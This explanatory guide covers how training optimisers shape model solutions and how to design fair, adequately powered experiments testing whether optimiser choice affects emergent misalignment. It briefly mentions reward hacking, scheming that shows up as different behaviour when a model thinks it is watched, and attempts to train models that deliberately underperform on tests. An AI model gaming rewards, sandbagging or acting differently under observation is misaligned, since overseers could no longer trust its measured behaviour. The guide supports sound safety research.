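Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that researchers focus too much on how fast optimisers train networks and too little on the kind of solution they reach. They think the optimiser limits which functions a network can learn in practice, much as the architecture does, and that researchers could design optimisers to produce properties such as sparsity or less forgetting.

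Their experiments are small. In one, they trained a network on three versions of a handwritten-digit task in sequence, each with the pixels rearranged differently, and tuned SGD, AdamW and Shampoo separately. The network trained with Shampoo forgot the earlier versions least, and its internal representation used fewer dimensions. In another, a network learned pairs of digits in sequence. Adam caused much more forgetting than Shampoo, and lowering Adam's learning rate did not help.

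Pascanu and colleagues describe these examples as closer to thought experiments than to a methodological contribution. The examples support the general claim that optimisers can change a network's properties, but not a prediction about any particular property. For instance, Muon takes the same step as Shampoo in a simplified case, yet in the comparison of language models described earlier, Muon's representations used more dimensions than Adam's.

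Some users think that Moonshot AI's Kimi models answer differently from other models, and one online commenter speculated that Muon might be partly responsible. The same commenter noted that Moonshot puts a lot of effort into selecting its training data, which could explain the difference by itself. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), Zhipu AI also used Muon to pre-train GLM-4.5 and GLM-5, and DeepSeek used it to pre-train DeepSeek-V4. If Muon gave models a distinctive character, these models should share it. Testing the idea properly would require training two models on the same data with different optimisers.

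### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

In reinforcement learning, a model generates its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. This stage matters for alignment because a model can learn to earn reward in ways its developers did not intend. Several comparisons from 2026 show how the optimiser affects performance at this stage.

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Adam?*, trained models on mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. The table gives the average score on six tests, with answers limited to about 3,000 tokens:

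| Model | AdamW | SGD | SGD with momentum | RMSProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 55.6 | 55.8 | 47.1 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 46.0 | 48.6 | 48.9 | 46.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.2 | 29.4 | 27.4 | 29.5 |

In reinforcement learning, plain SGD did about as well as AdamW, even though it usually trains transformers poorly on text. One likely reason is that Adam's denominators varied much less between weights than in supervised fine-tuning, so dividing by them made less difference. Momentum would also be less useful, because the cosine between past gradients and the current one was about zero, compared with 0.997 in supervised fine-tuning.

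The smaller differences in the table may be noise. Two of the six tests are AIME mathematics competitions with 30 problems each, so one answer changes the score on that test by 3.3 points. Those two tests account for the whole gap between 55.8 and 47.1 in the first row.

SGD also altered far fewer parameters, between 0.01% and 0.16% depending on the task and model, compared with 8% to 13% for AdamW. This doesn't show that SGD is less likely to disturb a model's values, because changing a few weights can have a large effect on behaviour, and Mukherjee and colleagues measured performance on mathematics and coding, not values.

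*The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues, 2026) compared AdamW and Muon in the same kind of training, running each three times with different random seeds. On the MATH-500 test, Qwen3-1.7B scored 77.8 with AdamW (standard deviation 1.6) and 78.2 with Muon (standard deviation 0.6). Forgetting was small with both optimisers. It depended more on how far the model's outputs had moved from those of the original model than on the learning rate or on how far the weights had moved.

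Larger differences appeared when models learned to act over many steps. In *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?*, Ruan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained models on simulated household tasks. In one setting with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, the success rate late in training was 55% with Muon, compared with 29% with AdamW. But at the learning rates used, Muon's updates to the main weight matrices were 3.5 times as large as AdamW's. When they made the updates equally large, Muon's advantage in late success disappeared. In a setting with a 3-billion-parameter model, tuning AdamW's learning rate nearly removed Muon's lead in overall progress.

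Step size therefore explains much of what looked like an effect of the optimiser. The difference still matters, because AdamW's training collapsed at learning rates only a few times higher than its best one, while Muon remained stable with larger steps. Training with larger steps could move a model further from its original behaviour in the same number of steps. These comparisons cover only task performance and forgetting, so the effect on reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how it is scored, still needs to be tested separately.

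### Designing a fair comparison

To test whether SGD, AdamW and Muon lead to different amounts of emergent misalignment, a researcher first has to decide at which stage of training to vary the optimiser. Changing it only for fine-tuning takes little compute, but most available base models were pre-trained with AdamW. This may put Muon at a disadvantage, because its updates differ from those that shaped the model. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* calls this problem optimiser mismatch and attributes it to the optimisers' different implicit biases.

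Zhao and colleagues separated the two stages by pre-training models with 1.2 billion parameters with each optimiser and then fine-tuning each model with both. These are the average scores on six ability tests:

| Pre-training | Fine-tuned with AdamW | Fine-tuned with Muon | Gain from Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, 24 billion tokens | 15.8 | 17.2 | +1.4 |
| Muon, 24 billion tokens | 17.0 | 18.8 | +1.8 |
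| AdamW, 193 billion tokens | 22.0 | 21.9 | −0.1 |
| Muon, 193 billion tokens | 24.7 | 27.6 | +2.9 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that developers can choose the optimisers for pre-training and fine-tuning largely independently. The shorter runs support this, since fine-tuning with Muon produced similar gains for both base models. But in the longer runs, it helped only the model pre-trained with Muon. The 3-point difference between the gains is large compared with the spread between seeds. However, the seeds repeat only the fine-tuning, so the difference could come from something particular to the two base models. Tests that used only models pre-trained with AdamW could not have shown this difference.

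Each optimiser also needs its own search for a learning rate, because a fixed conversion between them is unreliable. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that Muon's best rate was about a third of AdamW's, while in the reinforcement-learning experiments of Zhao and colleagues it was two to four times AdamW's. In continued pre-training, Zhao and colleagues found that the benefit of keeping the same optimiser disappeared when they tuned the learning rate for each setting instead of using one rate for every run. The researcher should choose the rate by loss on held-out data from the fine-tuning task, because choosing it by the amount of misalignment would bias the result the test is meant to measure.

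Even well-tuned optimisers can end at different losses, so the researcher should save checkpoints of each model during training and compare those with equal training loss. The gap between AdamW and Muon may be small. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, their best held-out losses differed by at most 0.012. SGD may need many more steps to reach the same loss, so it helps to also report results after equal amounts of data. In reinforcement learning, the researcher would match average reward instead of loss.

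All runs should start from the same weights and see the examples in the same order. (In reinforcement learning, only the prompts can be the same, because each model writes its own answers.) Batch size and schedule should then vary one at a time. If Muon's effect appears only at large batch sizes, it may come from the amount of noise. A further run in which the optimisers make equally large updates, like the one by Ruan and colleagues, shows whether step size is responsible. Each run should also record how far the model's answers have moved from the original model's. An optimiser may cause misalignment by changing the model more, in which case a lower learning rate might fix the problem.

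Finally, the test questions have to differ from the training data, because the models were matched on how well they fit that data. Zhang and colleagues used 24 questions from the original work on emergent misalignment, 320 about harmful behaviour and 1,414 of the kind users commonly ask. They also scored whether answers were coherent, since a damaged model can produce nonsense that a judge mistakes for malice. A control model fine-tuned on good data is useful because such data can also cause misalignment. In their experiments, fine-tuning on even the highest-rated human answers to chemistry questions caused some broad misalignment, though less than fine-tuning on the lowest-rated ones.

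Emergent misalignment differs from scheming, because a model that gives harmful advice to anyone who asks is not hiding anything. A test for scheming would compare the model's behaviour when it has reason to think it is being watched with its behaviour when it does not. One researcher has said that colleagues tried different optimisers to produce models that deliberately underperform on tests, but did not succeed.

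### How many runs are enough

Two runs with the same optimiser usually give different results, because they differ in their random choices. Let s be the standard deviation between such runs and d the difference that the researcher wants to detect. For a test at the usual 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of runs per optimiser is about

n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · s² / d²

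With a spread of 3 points and a difference of 4 points, this gives 2 × 7.84 × 9/16 = 8.8, or about 9 runs per optimiser. The formula assumes the spread is already known, and estimating it from the same runs raises the number to about 10. Halving the difference to 2 points quadruples the formula's result, to about 36 runs.

A spread of 3 points is realistic for a single test, since the standard deviations on individual tests ranged from about 0.1 to 4 points across the supervised fine-tuning experiments of Zhao and colleagues. With that spread and three runs per optimiser, the formula gives a detectable difference of about 7 points. The true figure is higher because three runs give a poor estimate of the spread. Three runs per optimiser can therefore miss an effect that would matter for safety.

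Comparing three optimisers requires three pairwise tests, which makes a chance difference more likely. Dividing the 5% significance level by three corrects for this and raises the number of runs needed from 9 to about 12. Pairing runs that share starting weights and data order can lower the number. If the results of paired runs have a correlation of 0.5, the same formula gives about 5 pairs, or 7 after allowing for the unknown spread.

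Comparing optimisers requires several training runs with each one, as well as many answers from each model. If a model gives misaligned answers 20% of the time, a sample of 100 independent answers has a standard error of 4 points, as large as the difference the researcher hopes to find. A sample of 1,200 reduces this to about 1.2 points. But more answers from one model don't show how much another run with the same optimiser would differ.

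Measuring rare behaviour requires far larger samples. If a model never misbehaves in 3,000 independent tests, its rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as 0.1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Models trained with two different optimisers could both never misbehave in these tests, even if one has ten times the other's rate of misbehaviour.

### Common faults and how to recognise them

Most faulty comparisons leave a visible trace in the results:

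| Fault | How it shows |
|---|---|
| One learning rate for every optimiser | The ranking changes at another rate, or an optimiser does best at the edge of the range tried |
| Unequal training loss | Plotted against loss, the results for all optimisers fall on one curve |
| Unequal step sizes | The difference disappears when the updates are equally large |
| Batch size or schedule changed along with the optimiser | Changing that setting alone reproduces the difference |
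| Base models from only one pre-training optimiser | The difference shrinks or reverses with a base model from another optimiser |
| Answers counted as if they were separate runs | The error bars are tiny, but a new seed gives a result far outside them |
| Too few answers per model | The gap shrinks as the sample grows |
| Damaged models counted as misaligned | Coherence and general ability fall along with the alignment score |
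| Different judges for different models | The gap changes when one judge scores all the answers |
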